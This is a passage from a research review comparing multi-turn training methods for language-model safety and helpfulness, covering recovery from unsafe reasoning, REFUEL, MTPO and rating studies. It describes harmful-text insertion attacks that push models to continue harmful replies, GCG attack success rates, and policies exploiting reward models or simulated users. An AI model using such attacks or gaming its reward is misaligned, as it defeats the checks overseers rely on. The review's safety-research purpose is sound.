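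The reward gives some reason to expect this result. Reasoning that becomes unsafe and then recovers receives the same reward of 1 as reasoning that stays safe throughout, so, as in the two-turn example, the incentive to avoid unsafe reasoning weakens as recovery improves. DAPO strengthens this effect because it discards any group of replies whose rewards are all equal. If all 16 replies to a harmful request end safely, the model learns nothing from them, even if ten included unsafe reasoning.

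Peng and colleagues came closer to testing recovery practice by itself. In training, they varied the share of harmful requests that came with planted unsafe reasoning, from 25% to 100%. At 100%, the model never practised starting its own reasoning on a harmful request. It gave fewer safe answers than models trained on a mixture, and the researchers concluded that it hadn't learned to begin safely. But it still did better than a model trained with plain reinforcement learning on both direct and adversarial requests, even when the test included no planted reasoning. Recovery practice therefore improved answers from a clean start, though the best results required training on clean starts too.

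Much of that improvement may still be recovery. On WildJailbreak, again with no planted reasoning, the standard RECAP model reconsidered its reasoning in 74% of replies, compared with 44% for plain reinforcement learning. When reasoning was planted, the model often first reconsidered late in its reply, and in 12% of cases it did so in the last quarter of what it wrote. A model can also reconsider safe reasoning, so these figures don't give an entry rate either.

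Starting the models from *safe* reasoning during training made them less safe than plain reinforcement learning did. A model given good reasoning can earn the reward by continuing it, so it doesn't learn to start well on its own or to recover from unsafe reasoning.

### Recovery from the worst point in a refusal

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, returned to supervised training and asked whether harmful openings are the right examples to train on. They see shallow alignment as one result of language models' broader tendency to continue whatever text comes before. If that is right, harmful text should be dangerous anywhere in a reply. They tested this by inserting a short harmful passage at a random point in a refusal and having the model continue from there. Safety-trained Llama and Gemma models continued the harmful text more than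 75% of the time.

Their theory also offers a reason why safety training stays shallow. Suppose the untrained model, once a refusal has begun, already predicts each next token with a probability above 1 − ε. Lyu and colleagues prove that the gradient of that prediction with respect to the weights is then smaller than

$$C\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$$

where *C* limits how strongly the model's raw scores depend on its weights. When ε is tiny, later tokens contribute almost nothing to training, and the opening words receive most of the change. In the models they measured, however, the probability of later tokens settled at around 0.5. At that level the bound is simply *C*, so it guarantees very little, although the probabilities do rise after the opening as the theory predicts.

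They trained on the same 256 requests as Qi and colleagues. They cut each refusal at 32 random points and added 50 tokens of the harmful reply at each. They then picked the point where the model was most likely to continue the harmful reply relative to restarting a refusal, and trained it to give the full refusal from there. The method shares features with both RECAP and Self-ReSET, since the harmful text comes from a stored dataset but its placement depends on the current model. Unlike either, it teaches one fixed response instead of letting the model generate its own recovery.

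The researchers compared this with training on ordinary refusals and with training on harmful openings. The table shows how often two attacks with 50 tokens of harmful text succeeded against Llama-2-7B-Chat.

| Extra training | Harmful text inserted into a refusal | Harmful text at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 80% | 80% |
| Refusals after harmful openings | 22% | 9% |
| Refusals from the worst insertion point | 3% | 11% |

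More training in refusing from a clean start left the model as vulnerable as before, so avoidance training did not teach recovery here. Practice on openings only partly transferred to insertions. However, the count is crude because an attack was marked as failed if any of a list of refusal phrases appeared in the next 50 tokens. A model that apologised and then carried on would have counted as safe.

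Lyu and colleagues also tried four attacks that change only the request and let the model begin its own reply. GCG's success rate fell from 34.5% to 2.5%, and the other three, which had rarely worked before, fell to 1% or less. The safety training therefore helped even when the reply didn't begin with harmful text, although every refusal in the training data followed a harmful passage and the only replies that began normally were answers to harmless requests.

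That could still be a general effect of extra refusal training. The target was the same refusal a model would give with no unsafe text before it, so training may have made those words more likely in every context. Running the four attacks on the model trained on ordinary refusals would test this, but the published comparison includes only the original model. It also gives only the final success rate, which again does not separate replies that never went wrong from those that recovered.

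### When the user has already read it

In RECAP and Self-ReSET, the unsafe passage is part of the model's reasoning. If the user sees only the answer, a model that corrects its course before answering has usually done no harm, and a reward based on the answer alone is reasonable. Qi and colleagues' examples are a borderline case because the harmful text is in the reply. A user reading the reply as it is generated would see the first step of the instructions before the refusal.

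Stopping and declining is the best response in most of these tests, but it is no longer enough once the user has read a whole unsafe turn. Self-ReSET's reward would correctly give 0 for refusing to help the user with stinging eyes, because the request is harmless. But it would give 1 for a pleasant, safe answer about eye drops that never mentioned the gas.

Recovery may be easier in a new turn than partway through a reply, because the model may be better placed to recognise that what it wrote was harmful. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) examined the internal activity of models partway through harmful replies. When the researchers inserted the markers that normally open an assistant's turn, a simple classifier could detect the harmful text much more clearly from the activity at those markers than from the activity at the last word the model had written. The signal grew stronger the further the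 harmful reply had gone. A new turn already begins with these markers, so they don't need to be inserted. The model may still not act on what it recognises, since models that had correctly rejected a wrong draft still tended to copy its structure.

The next turn also starts with a message from the user, who may object, as in Ung and colleagues' dialogues, or ask for more of the same. Because the model writes all of its own reasoning, Self-ReSET can restart that reasoning the moment it turns unsafe. To do the same with a finished turn, a developer would need a real or simulated user to reply to the bad advice first, and a reward that depends on whether the model then corrects it.

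## REFUEL: training the last turn compared with training every turn

A model needs a user who responds to it to practise recovering from bad advice that the user has already read. Gao and colleagues' method, REFUEL, simulates that user. The current model holds a whole conversation with the simulated user, and training can then improve any of the model's replies. The usual approach takes a stored conversation and trains only the last reply. Gao and colleagues designed REFUEL to deal with covariate shift, the mismatch between the conversation histories used in training and those that occur in use.

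### Small errors that compound

Researchers encountered this problem in imitation learning, where a program learns to act by copying an expert. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) used a racing game as one of the tests in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. A good driver rarely leaves the middle of the road, so recordings of good driving contain few examples of getting back from the edge. A program that copies them will eventually make a small error and end up at the edge, where it has had little practice and is likely to make another error.

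Suppose the program makes an error with probability ε in the situations the expert meets. If errors had no effect on later steps, it would make *T*ε errors on average in *T* steps. But one error can put it in unfamiliar situations for the rest of the run, so the worst case is about *T*²ε. With a 1% error rate over 20 steps, that is up to about 4 errors instead of 0.2.

The bound is better when ε is the error rate in situations that the program itself reaches. The extra cost is then at most *uT*ε, where *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total if the expert takes over immediately. In the driving example, *u* is small if the driver can quickly steer back to the middle. In the invented two-turn example, an expert would be as safe taking over after a harmful first reply as after a harmless one, so *u* would be about *c*, the harm that remains after a quick correction.

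Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger (dataset aggregation) to get training data from the right situations. The program acts, the expert labels each situation the program reached with the correct action, and the program retrains on all examples collected so far.

Stored histories cause the same trouble in dialogue. As training changes the model, its replies move away from the stored ones and users respond to them differently, so by the third turn the history may resemble nothing in the dataset. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, derive a bound for this case. Over *H* turns, the expected total rewards of the new policy and of the policy that wrote the data differ by at most

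$$R_{\max}\sum_{i=0}^{H-1}(H-i)\,\varepsilon_i$$

where *R*<sub>max</sub> is the largest reward for a turn and ε<sub>i</sub> measures how much the two policies differ at turn *i*, counting from zero. In a five-turn conversation, a difference in the first reply counts five times as much as the same difference in the last. The bound works in both directions, since a policy that improved on the data would also differ from it. It limits the possible damage without predicting how much will occur.

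Wang and colleagues illustrate the problem with a maths tutor trained only on flawless conversations, so its training data included none of its own mistakes. Red-team data has almost the opposite problem, because its histories are full of harmful turns that other models wrote.

### Two endings from one turn

For each training example, REFUEL starts with an opening question from a dataset, then picks a conversation length *H* between one and five turns and a turn *h* within it. The current model and the simulated user talk until turn *H*. REFUEL then goes back to turn *h*, has the model write a second reply to the same history, and continues the conversation to turn *H* again. A reward model scores both complete conversations.

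Write *x* for the shared history, *y* and *y*′ for the two replies, and τ and τ′ for the complete conversations. Let *d*(*y*) be the change that an update makes to the log-probability of reply *y*, which is log π<sub>new</sub>(*y* | *x*) − log π<sub>old</sub>(*y* | *x*). The loss is

$$\left(\frac{d(y)-d(y')}{\eta}-\big[r(\tau)-r(\tau')\big]\right)^2$$

Here η controls how far one round of training moves the policy. Suppose *h* is 1 and η is 0.1. In the first run, the model recommends mixing bleach and ammonia, and the finished conversation scores −2. In the second, it recommends diluted bleach, and the conversation scores 3. The first score minus the second is −5, so the loss reaches zero when the probability of recommending the mixture, relative to that of recommending diluted bleach, has fallen to about 0.61 (*e*<sup>−0.5</sup>) times its earlier value.

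The derivation follows that of DPO, with the Q-value in place of the reward. The normalising constant *Z* again cancels between two replies to the same history, so the correct target is the difference between their Q-values. These values are unknown, but a reply's Q-value is the average final reward over all the ways the conversation could continue, and each run samples one of these at random. The difference between two final rewards is therefore right on average, though a single pair may be misleading because the simulated user happened to ask something awkward. Training with a squared loss on noisy targets fits their average, so the noise tends to cancel over many pairs. Other methods train a second network, called a critic, to predict Q-values, which takes a lot of extra memory.

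REFUEL thus gives the first reply a label that depends on what happened afterwards. But the reward model has to compare two conversations that may differ in several turns. Final-turn comparisons don't determine how different histories score relative to each other, so a reward model trained only on them might rank the two conversations wrongly. Gao and colleagues used existing reward models without modifying them.

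### The baselines

The experiments vary whether training covers the last turn or every turn, and whether the history comes from a dataset or from the current model. REFUEL trains on every turn, with histories from the current model. The other three combinations are baselines in which the model generates both replies itself. A fourth baseline trains on the last turn and takes both the history and the replies from the dataset.

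Gao and colleagues ran each baseline with DPO, RLOO (a reinforcement learning method) and REBEL (their earlier single-turn method). REBEL uses the same squared loss as REFUEL, so it gives the cleanest comparison. They trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on opening questions from UltraInteract, a set of maths, coding and logic problems, while the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 simulated the user. GPT-4 then compared each trained model's conversations with those of the original Llama 3, so a win rate of 50% means no improvement. The table gives averages over five turns.

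| Turns trained | History | Replies | RLOO | DPO | REBEL loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last | Stored | Stored | 46.4% | 45.8% | 46.7% |
| Last | Stored | New | 44.3% | 51.6% | 51.5% |
| Last | On-policy | New | 48.0% | 53.7% | 54.2% |
| Every | Stored | New | 50.2% | 52.7% | 54.2% |
| Every | On-policy | New | – | – | 56.3%, then 56.6% (REFUEL) |

The two REFUEL figures are for its first and second rounds of training. With the REBEL loss, switching from stored to on-policy histories added 2.7 points to the win rate, training on every turn instead of only the last also added 2.7, and doing both added 4.8. Each win rate comes from 500 test conversations and has a margin of error of about four points at any one turn. A single gap of this size is therefore weak evidence, but both changes helped with all three algorithms.

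It is less clear whether training every turn or using on-policy histories helps more. Gao and colleagues write that methods with on-policy histories consistently do better, but with RLOO, training every turn with stored histories beat training only the last turn with on-policy ones. A larger gain came from replacing stored replies with new ones without changing the history, which added 5.9 points for DPO and 4.8 for REBEL.

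UltraInteract's histories differ from the on-policy ones in more than authorship. Yuan, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing LLM Reasoning Generalists with Preference Trees*, built the dataset so that a correct answer ends the conversation and an incorrect one continues into the next turn. Any earlier assistant turns in a stored history are therefore wrong, much as those in Anthropic's red-team data are harmful. After each wrong answer, GPT-4, given the correct one, plays a critic who points out the error, whereas Gao and colleagues told their simulated user only to ask the next question.

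The stored-history baselines were therefore trained to correct mistakes under expert criticism, but tested in conversations where the user often just moves on. Some of their disadvantage may come from this change in the user's behaviour.

### From the first turn to the fifth

The next table gives the results for the REBEL loss by turn. The last two columns show how many training examples directly compared first replies and how many compared fifth replies. I have not found these counts stated anywhere, but they follow from the mix of conversation lengths.

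| Training | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 | Examples training first reply | Examples training fifth reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last turn, stored history and replies | 51.6% | 46.0% | 45.4% | 48.4% | 42.2% | 77% | 1.4% |
| Last turn, stored history | 60.0% | 51.2% | 51.6% | 46.4% | 48.4% | 54% | 3.2% |
| Last turn, on-policy history | 55.2% | 51.6% | 54.2% | 52.4% | 57.8% | 20% | 20% |
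| Every turn, stored history | 58.3% | 53.2% | 53.8% | 51.0% | 54.6% | 72% | 0.6% |
| REFUEL, first round | 54.6% | 53.6% | 57.8% | 56.2% | 59.4% | 46% | 4% |

Last-turn training on stored histories has the best first-turn score in the table, 60.0%, and falls to 48.4% by turn five. The first-turn score is not evidence that training on last turns carries over to first turns, because 54% of the training conversations had only one turn, so this method trained the model directly on first replies.

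Few stored conversations reach a fifth turn, but that shortage can't explain the weak result there. REFUEL picks a turn at random within each conversation, so it trained on fifth replies only slightly more often (4% of examples against 3.2%), yet it scored 11 points higher on that turn. REFUEL's histories and its longer-term reward are more likely explanations, but these two results don't separate their effects.

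By turn five, REFUEL also beat the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, which scored 55.4%. The larger model was far ahead on the first turn, at 70.4%, and still had a higher average.

A model can have a high win rate and still not correct its own mistakes. Gao and colleagues include a conversation in which REFUEL's model is asked for the fewest square tiles that cover a room 8 m 47 cm by 7 m 77 cm. The model converts the second length to 877 cm instead of 777 and uses the resulting area through all five turns. It never gets close to the correct answer, which is 13,431 tiles, each 7 cm wide. The researchers chose the conversation to show that the model avoids repeating calculations, which it does. The simulated user didn't object to the conversion, so the model wasn't prompted to correct it.

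### When the user's messages are fixed

In a second experiment, Gao and colleagues dropped the simulated user and took the user's messages in order from stored conversations. The model could write every reply, but the user's messages stayed the same whatever it wrote. In the mould conversation, the user's next message would still mention stinging eyes even if the model had recommended diluted bleach, so the user's later messages would never reflect the advantage of a good first reply.

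| Training, with the REBEL loss | Win rate, Anthropic HH | Win rate, UltraInteract |
|---|---|---|
| Last turn, stored history | 79.6% | 70.4% |
| Last turn, on-policy history | 80.2% | 73.4% |
| Every turn, stored history | 78.6% | 34.4% |
| REFUEL | 82.8% | 79.6% |

On HH, Anthropic's 2022 dialogue data, REFUEL beat the best baseline by 2.6 points, a lead that could easily be chance with 500 test conversations. Its lead on UltraInteract is larger.

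Training every turn on stored histories failed badly on UltraInteract. The REBEL and RLOO versions both lost to the original Llama 3 about two times in three (RLOO's win rate was 33.3%). Neither had trouble on HH, and both had done reasonably well with a simulated user, so training every turn on stored histories doesn't always fail. Gao and colleagues don't mention the UltraInteract failure when they discuss the results.

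One possible cause is that UltraInteract's stored messages contain criticism of particular wrong answers, so a model that has just written a new answer receives criticism of a different one. But REFUEL trained with the same mismatched messages and improved, so the mismatch can't be the whole explanation.

The HH experiment comes closest to covering harmful histories. Gao and colleagues used about 165,000 conversations, but the helpfulness data has only 118,000 comparisons, so their set must include red-team conversations. However, GPT-4 was asked only which dialogue was "more helpful". In the example they print, a user wants pranks to play on a "nerd" at school, and GPT-4 prefers the model that declines and suggests kinder ideas to one that repeats a flat refusal. That choice is sensible, but GPT-4 could choose a harmful answer by the same criterion if that answer were also useful to the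 user.

### Later tests of stored histories

*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* provides the clearest evidence that covariate shift affects recovery. The paper describes a model trained on a fixed set of wrong answers to maths problems, each followed by a correction. As training went on, the model got better at correcting stored first attempts, even on problems held back from training, but substantially worse at correcting its own. Tests that used only stored attempts would have shown steady improvement and missed this decline.

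Fine-tuning on pairs of wrong and correct answers also taught the model less correction than the overall score suggested, because most of the improvement came from leaving correct answers alone. The share of problems that the model first got wrong and then corrected rose only from 4.6% to 5.4%, while the share where it changed a correct answer to a wrong one fell from 15.8% to 3.6%.

Wang and colleagues compared stored and self-generated histories using a small Gemma model. They also fine-tuned the simulated user, because an untrained one tends to accept bad work, and the model can learn to exploit this.

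| Training | Maths tutoring, accuracy | Document editing, similarity to the target text (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3% | 32.2 |
| Stored histories | 85.0% | 33.8 |
| Simulated user | 89.3% | 26.1 |
| Fine-tuned simulated user | 91.5% | 34.6 |

Self-generated histories remove one mismatch but add another if the simulated user behaves unlike a real one. For example, if the simulated user thanks the assistant for the bleach-and-ammonia recipe and then asks about grout, the assistant doesn't learn how to respond to a user whose eyes are stinging. On document editing, training the assistant with a simulated user that had not been fine-tuned gave worse results than not training it at all. Wang and colleagues say their fine-tuned user matches human behaviour, although it learned from conversations in which a much larger language model played the user.

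A flawed reward also remains a problem when the training histories change. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) trained a policy in conversations with a simulated user and scored each reply in context. The policy still exploited the reward model with some of the tricks it had used in single-turn training, such as asking several questions in one reply.

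*DRIFT* (2026) comes closest to separating avoidance from recovery, but only for wrong answers. Models trained on single turns did almost as well over several attempts at maths problems as models trained on multiple turns, mainly because their first answers were right more often. They didn't learn to use feedback that an answer was wrong, and they gained little outside maths. The models trained on multiple turns did learn to use this feedback, and their gains extended to other subjects. On multiple-choice questions, however, some of this apparent recovery came from the model guessing again among the remaining options.

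Stored histories aren't always a handicap. In *COBALT*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) stored transcripts of a model making up to three attempts at programming problems, with test results after each attempt, then trained models to write only the next attempt from each point. On its fourth attempt, a Qwen3 model trained this way solved 34.9% of problems on a coding benchmark. Other researchers had reported 30.5% and 33.1% for two methods that generate fresh multi-turn conversations during training. Chen and colleagues warn that the comparison isn't controlled because the training data and set-ups differed.

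Their explanation is that programming is "one-step recoverable". A new program can completely replace a bad one, so a bad attempt loses at most one turn's reward, which means *u* is small in Ross and colleagues' terms. The stored histories also came from a fine-tuned version of the same model, which probably kept the covariate shift small. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) takes a middle course, approaching multi-turn training through repeated rounds of single-turn training.

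Developers can also edit stored histories to give a model practice with rare situations. Chen and colleagues swapped the expected outputs of two test cases, so that correct programs appeared to fail, and added transcripts with this misleading feedback to the training data. Before they added the transcripts, the Qwen3 model's accuracy under misleading feedback fell from 47.0% to 41.4% over a conversation. After training with them, it rose from 47.7% to 50.5%.

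### Harmful histories

A model that has already had safety training rarely produces harmful turns. If its first reply is harmful 5% of the time, only 5% of its two-turn conversations can be used to train recovery from a harmful turn. In a red-team dataset, most conversations can include one. Switching from red-team data to on-policy histories may therefore make the recovery examples more realistic but much less common.

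Gao and colleagues did not vary how harmful the histories were, and their tests would probably have missed this drawback. Every model started from an opening question and wrote its own replies, and Llama 3 had already had safety training. A baseline that had learned to recover well from stored harmful turns would therefore have had little chance to do so.

REFUEL's theoretical guarantee doesn't ensure that a model will respond well after its own harmful turns. Gao and colleagues prove that REFUEL can match any policy that the training data covers, provided the regression is accurate. The data covers a policy if the conversation histories that the policy often reaches also appear reasonably often in training. A good policy rarely reaches a history containing its own harmful advice, so the guarantee can hold even if the trained model behaves terribly in such conversations.

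In *MTSA*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) applied REFUEL's loss to conversations in which another model attacks the target model for up to five turns. At first, when the target often gave harmful replies, they used a safety prompt to produce a safer version of each one and continued the conversation from there. The loss compares two replies to the same history by how the conversation ends after each one, so it can train the target to avoid the reply that went wrong. The same comparison trains the target to recover when it is applied later in an attack that has already succeeded.

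Guo and colleagues argue that training only the last turn generalises poorly because harm builds up over a conversation. They report that three rounds of their training made the target model safer in both single-turn and multi-turn tests without making it refuse more harmless requests. Either kind of training could have produced that improvement.

To separate them, a developer could build two sets of conversations matched for length and topic, one with harmful earlier turns and one without, and train a model on each. The developer would then need to test each model from clean openings and from harmful turns it had written itself. Those turns would be hard to collect from a well-behaved model, so the developer might have to attack it thousands of times and keep the few conversations in which it failed, much as Self-ReSET stores a model's unsafe reasoning.

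## Education Dialogue: labels on turns compared with labels on conversations

REFUEL compares conversations that are identical up to a chosen turn. A judge can also compare two conversations that share only their starting task, so bad earlier turns can count against one of them. Shani and colleagues tested such conversation-level labels by training a model to teach.

In the researchers' Education Dialogue environment, a teacher model gives a simulated student a lesson on one topic, such as photosynthesis or the Cold War. The student prefers to learn in a particular way, such as through discussion or hands-on work, and may become anxious or rude if the lesson takes another form. The teacher doesn't know this preference in advance. Google's Gemini Ultra wrote example lessons of roughly 10 to 15 turns, and the researchers fine-tuned one small model on them to play the teacher and another to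 play the student. Gemini was also the judge. The researchers told it to consider more than whether the student had understood the topic, and described a good lesson as clear and enthusiastic, with a student who feels free to ask questions and disagree.

Some of the histories in these lessons are flawed, though in a milder way than dangerous advice, which nobody gives. The prompts gave the teacher only a small chance of success and sometimes included instructions to blame the student or give up. In one of the published lessons, a student says they are anxious and learn better through discussion. The teacher calls class discussions a waste of time and then says it is the student's own fault if they don't understand. In another, the teacher plans to lecture but makes a small recovery by agreeing to try discussion when the student says they would prefer it.

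### Two ways to judge a reply

For the turn-level baselines, the teacher model wrote two replies to the same history, and the judge chose between them. In the first baseline, the judge read the history and both replies, then predicted which reply would lead to a better lesson. Shani and colleagues say that human raters of multi-turn data commonly work this way.

In the second baseline, the teacher and student continued the lesson from each reply to the end, and the judge compared the two finished lessons instead of relying on a prediction. REFUEL also finishes the conversation twice, but it produces new pairs as the model changes. The baseline's labels were used to train a preference model before reinforcement learning began, so they reflected how well the original teacher carried on. If a model later learned to recover from the mixing advice, these labels would still penalise that advice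 as if it couldn't recover. That error might be useful to a developer who mainly wants the model to avoid giving the advice at all.

The experiment tests whether the judge should compare replies or whole lessons. It doesn't test training on the last turn alone, because both baselines train on every teacher turn.

### Comparing across histories

In the conversation-level methods, the judge compares two complete lessons on the same topic, which may differ from the first reply onward. A preference model trained on such pairs can learn that one history is worse than another, which final-turn comparisons do not determine.

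Multi-turn preference optimization (MTPO) uses these comparisons to train individual replies. The current policy gives two lessons on the same topic, and the preference model estimates the probability that the judge would prefer one to the other. A reply's Q-value is the probability that the lesson containing it will win, minus a penalty for drifting from the reference model. The updated policy is

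$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\beta\eta}\;\pi(y\mid x)^{1-\beta\eta}\;e^{\eta\,Q(x,y)}$$

π is the current policy, η is again the step size, and β is again the strength of the drift penalty. The symbol ∝ means that the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. Replies with higher Q-values become more likely, while the first two factors keep the new policy close to the reference policy and the current policy. Shani and colleagues prove that, for a policy stored as a table, repeated updates converge to a policy that no other policy would beat more than half the time, once the drift penalty is included.

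The opposing lesson starts from the beginning, not from the history *x* that the reply continues. The researchers acknowledge that this may seem odd, but they chose it because the best policy should beat every alternative, including policies that would never have reached *x*.

In the mould example, conversations ending in either reply A or reply B would therefore usually lose to one that opened by recommending diluted bleach. This doesn't affect the choice between A and B, because the rescaling removes anything that changes both Q-values equally. But it lowers the Q-value of the mixing advice one turn earlier, when the policy could still have avoided the problem.

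The same comparison can weaken the incentive to recover. Take the invented policy that gives a harmful first reply 40% of the time and follows it with a harmful second reply in 80% of those cases. Let the harmful first reply be the mixing advice and the second reply be either A or B. Suppose the judge prefers any conversation with a safe start to any that opens with the mixture, prefers A to B after the mixture, and otherwise chooses at random. Leaving out the drift penalty, the chances of winning are:

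| Mixture recommended | Safe first reply | Mixing advice | Reply A after the mixture | Reply B after the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% of the time | 70% | 20% | 36% | 16% |
| 5% of the time | 52.5% | 2.5% | 4.5% | 2% |

The gap at the first turn is 50 points in both rows, so the incentive to avoid the mixture stays the same. At the second turn, the gap between A and B falls from 20 points to 2.5. Almost every opposing conversation now starts safely, so a conversation that starts with the mixing advice will probably lose whether or not the assistant gets the user out of the bathroom. If the opposing conversations had also started with that advice, A would have won 90% of the time and B 40%, however rare the advice had become.

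In the earlier two-turn example, a grader that scored only the last reply gave the model less reason to avoid harm as it got better at recovering. MTPO could give the model less reason to recover as it got better at avoiding harm. In principle, the conversation-level version of RLHF doesn't have this weakness, because it gives each finished conversation a fixed score, and the difference between two scores doesn't depend on how often the policy makes the original mistake.

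### Which labels worked better

Shani and colleagues trained teachers with RLHF on each kind of label, and with MTPO and a variant called MTPO-τ. During training, MTPO-τ generates lessons from a blend of the current policy and the reference model, which makes them more varied. Flan-T5 XL, a 3-billion-parameter model, then judged pairs of finished lessons. Each figure in the table is the share of comparisons that the teacher in that row won, averaged over three training runs per method, with 1,600 lessons per evaluation.

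| Training | Against the starting model | Against RLHF on predicted effects | Against RLHF on continued lessons |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF, predicted effects of replies | 84% | – | 52% |
| RLHF, continued lessons | 80% | 49% | – |
| RLHF, whole lessons | 79% | 60% | 59% |
| MTPO, whole lessons | 91% | 61% | 60% |
| MTPO-τ, whole lessons | 91% | 65% | 63% |

The conversation-level methods beat both turn-level versions of RLHF, but the evidence for conversation-level RLHF is fairly weak. Its results of 60% and 59% had standard deviations of 6 and 5 percentage points across runs, and it did slightly worse against the starting model than either turn-level version. MTPO-τ's lead was more consistent, with standard deviations of 2 to 3 points.

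MTPO differs from RLHF in its algorithm as well as its labels. Nash-MD is a closer baseline because it also trains a policy to win comparisons against itself, though it is a single-turn method. MTPO beat the two turn-level versions of Nash-MD in 72% and 70% of comparisons, so conversation-level labels helped this family of methods more than they helped RLHF.

The researchers also had Gemini Ultra compare the main methods on 1,000 lessons, with teacher models of 770 million and 3 billion parameters. RLHF on whole lessons beat RLHF on predicted effects 55% of the time with the smaller model and 82% with the larger one. MTPO-τ beat the same turn-level baseline 72% and 95% of the time, though the reverse entry in the published table implies 93% for the larger model. The advantage grew with size, but two sizes of a small, old model can't show whether that would continue.

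Shani and colleagues suggest three reasons for the results. A single reply's effect on a whole lesson is hard to judge, so the turn-level preference models may be inaccurate. Estimates of a reply's long-term value go out of date as the policy changes. And turn-level labels compare only replies to the same history, whereas MTPO also compares lessons that took different paths.

Comparing the two turn-level baselines partly tests the first reason. RLHF trained on continued lessons was no better than RLHF trained on predictions, although seeing the rest of the lesson should have helped the judge if its main difficulty was predicting what would happen next. Noise may have hidden the benefit, since an unlucky continuation can follow a good reply. The second and third reasons could also explain the tie, and no experiment distinguishes between them.

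The choice of judge probably favours the conversation-level methods too. Their training labels and the final test were both based on which finished lesson was better, while the first turn-level baseline trained on a different question. Gemini also supplied both the training labels and one set of test results. The researchers say they aimed to match Gemini's preferences, and that human ratings would only be a proxy for these. The results therefore show that conversation-level labels helped teachers score higher with a model judge, but this may not mean that real students would learn more.

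They also don't show whether the improved teachers were less likely to insult an anxious student or more likely to apologise afterwards. Someone could check by counting how often each teacher dismissed the student's preference, then restarting the lessons from those points.

### What turn labels offer

Comparing two whole lessons gives one label for all the teacher replies in them, whereas turn-level comparisons can give one for each reply. With only conversation-level labels, a developer still has to work out which replies made a lesson better or worse (the credit-assignment problem), and blaming every turn of a bad conversation adds noise. Turn-level raters can also work from stored conversations with real users, and need a simulated student only if the developer wants to continue the conversation from each reply.

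Finch, Finch and Choi (2022), in *Don't Forget Your ABC's*, measured how much information the two kinds of rating provide. Students held 400 conversations with four chatbots, and trained raters judged the conversations. The researchers checked how many of the six pairs of chatbots each method could tell apart, using about 32 conversations per chatbot. Average turn ratings of overall quality differed significantly for four pairs, while ratings of whole conversations differed significantly for one. Direct comparisons of two conversations also showed a significant difference for one pair.

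Rating every turn provided extra information but took 19.9 minutes per conversation, compared with 2.8 minutes for rating the whole conversation and 4.4 for comparing two conversations. These times cover eight qualities, and each conversation had about 15 chatbot turns, so rating one quality took roughly 10 seconds for a turn and roughly 20 for a whole conversation. The researchers suggest that whole-conversation ratings may still be the most cost-effective way to measure overall quality.

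Judging only how a conversation turned out can also miss bad turns that didn't affect the result. Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, trained maths tutors with 4 to 27 billion parameters using a simulated student. After each lesson, the student attempted a similar new problem, and the tutor's reward depended on how much the student had improved. During this test, the student could reread its own messages but not the tutor's, so giving away the answer wouldn't help.

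A tutor trained on this reward alone still handed over the solution in 61% of lessons, and its student improved as much as students of tutors that held back. Telling the student the answer did no measurable harm, so the reward did not discourage it. Macina and colleagues therefore had a model check each transcript and replaced the reward with a penalty if the tutor had handed over the solution or said anything false. In the earlier formula for the advantage of a safe first reply, this check supplies *c*, the penalty for a bad turn in itself. A conversation-level label can thus penalise individual bad turns if the grader looks for them.

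### How often raters agree

Labels are useful only if different raters would give roughly the same ones. Long conversations should be harder to rate consistently, because raters may notice different parts. In *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (2025), three people rated whole dialogues of about 20 messages, and their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was below 0.25 on every question (1 would be perfect agreement). The paper attributes the low agreement partly to personal taste and partly to raters focusing on different messages.

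Raters don't always agree much more on turns than on conversations. In *What is wrong with you?* (2022), three crowdworkers rated how much they liked each chatbot reply, and their agreement reached an alpha of only 0.31. Comparing turn and conversation ratings within the same study is more informative.

The largest difference comes from Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa. In *Domain-Independent turn-level Dialogue Quality Evaluation via User Satisfaction Estimation* (2019), annotators' ratings of single responses correlated at 0.94 with one another. When they rated the interaction up to that point instead, the correlation fell to 0.26. The correlation between their ratings and users' own satisfaction also fell, from 0.76 to 0.36. But most of the tasks came from domains where one request needs one response, and it is usually obvious whether a voice assistant has done what someone asked.

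Other studies found smaller differences. In *InterMT* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2025), people rated conversations containing text and images. Agreement was 83% to 86% on four qualities of individual turns and 81% to 84% on five qualities of whole conversations. The raters scored the turns first, which may have made their overall judgements more consistent. For most qualities, Finch and colleagues found similar agreement across turn ratings, conversation ratings and comparisons. They got more reliable answers from yes-or-no questions about specific behaviour in each turn, such as whether the chatbot had contradicted itself.

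Asking raters a specific question may therefore matter more for agreement than giving them a short text. That is encouraging for safety labels, because "Could following this advice injure someone?" is more specific than "Which lesson is better?". But raters who agree could all be making the same mistake.

Model judges seem to have more trouble rating whole conversations than people do. In the *InterMT* study, they agreed with human ratings of turns about 60% of the time and did much worse on conversations. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) reports that a model judge matches people best where people agree with one another, but all five human raters in that study agreed on only about a quarter of the items. If Gemini had similar trouble, the conversation-level labels in Education Dialogue may have been a worse guide to human preferences than the turn-level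 labels, even though they produced better results with model judges.

### What whole-conversation ratings notice

*Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (Smith, Hsu and colleagues, 2022) compared several ways of rating chatbots and found that none was clearly best. One test compared a chatbot fine-tuned on dialogue with one that wasn't fine-tuned and often made less sense. The fine-tuned bot won 93% of conversations when people chose between replies as they chatted, and 70% when people compared finished conversations. When two bots differed mainly in size, the larger one won 49% of conversations on turn-by-turn choices and 56% on whole-conversation comparisons. Smith and colleagues suggest that obvious faults may stand out more during a chat, while subtle differences may emerge only over a whole conversation.

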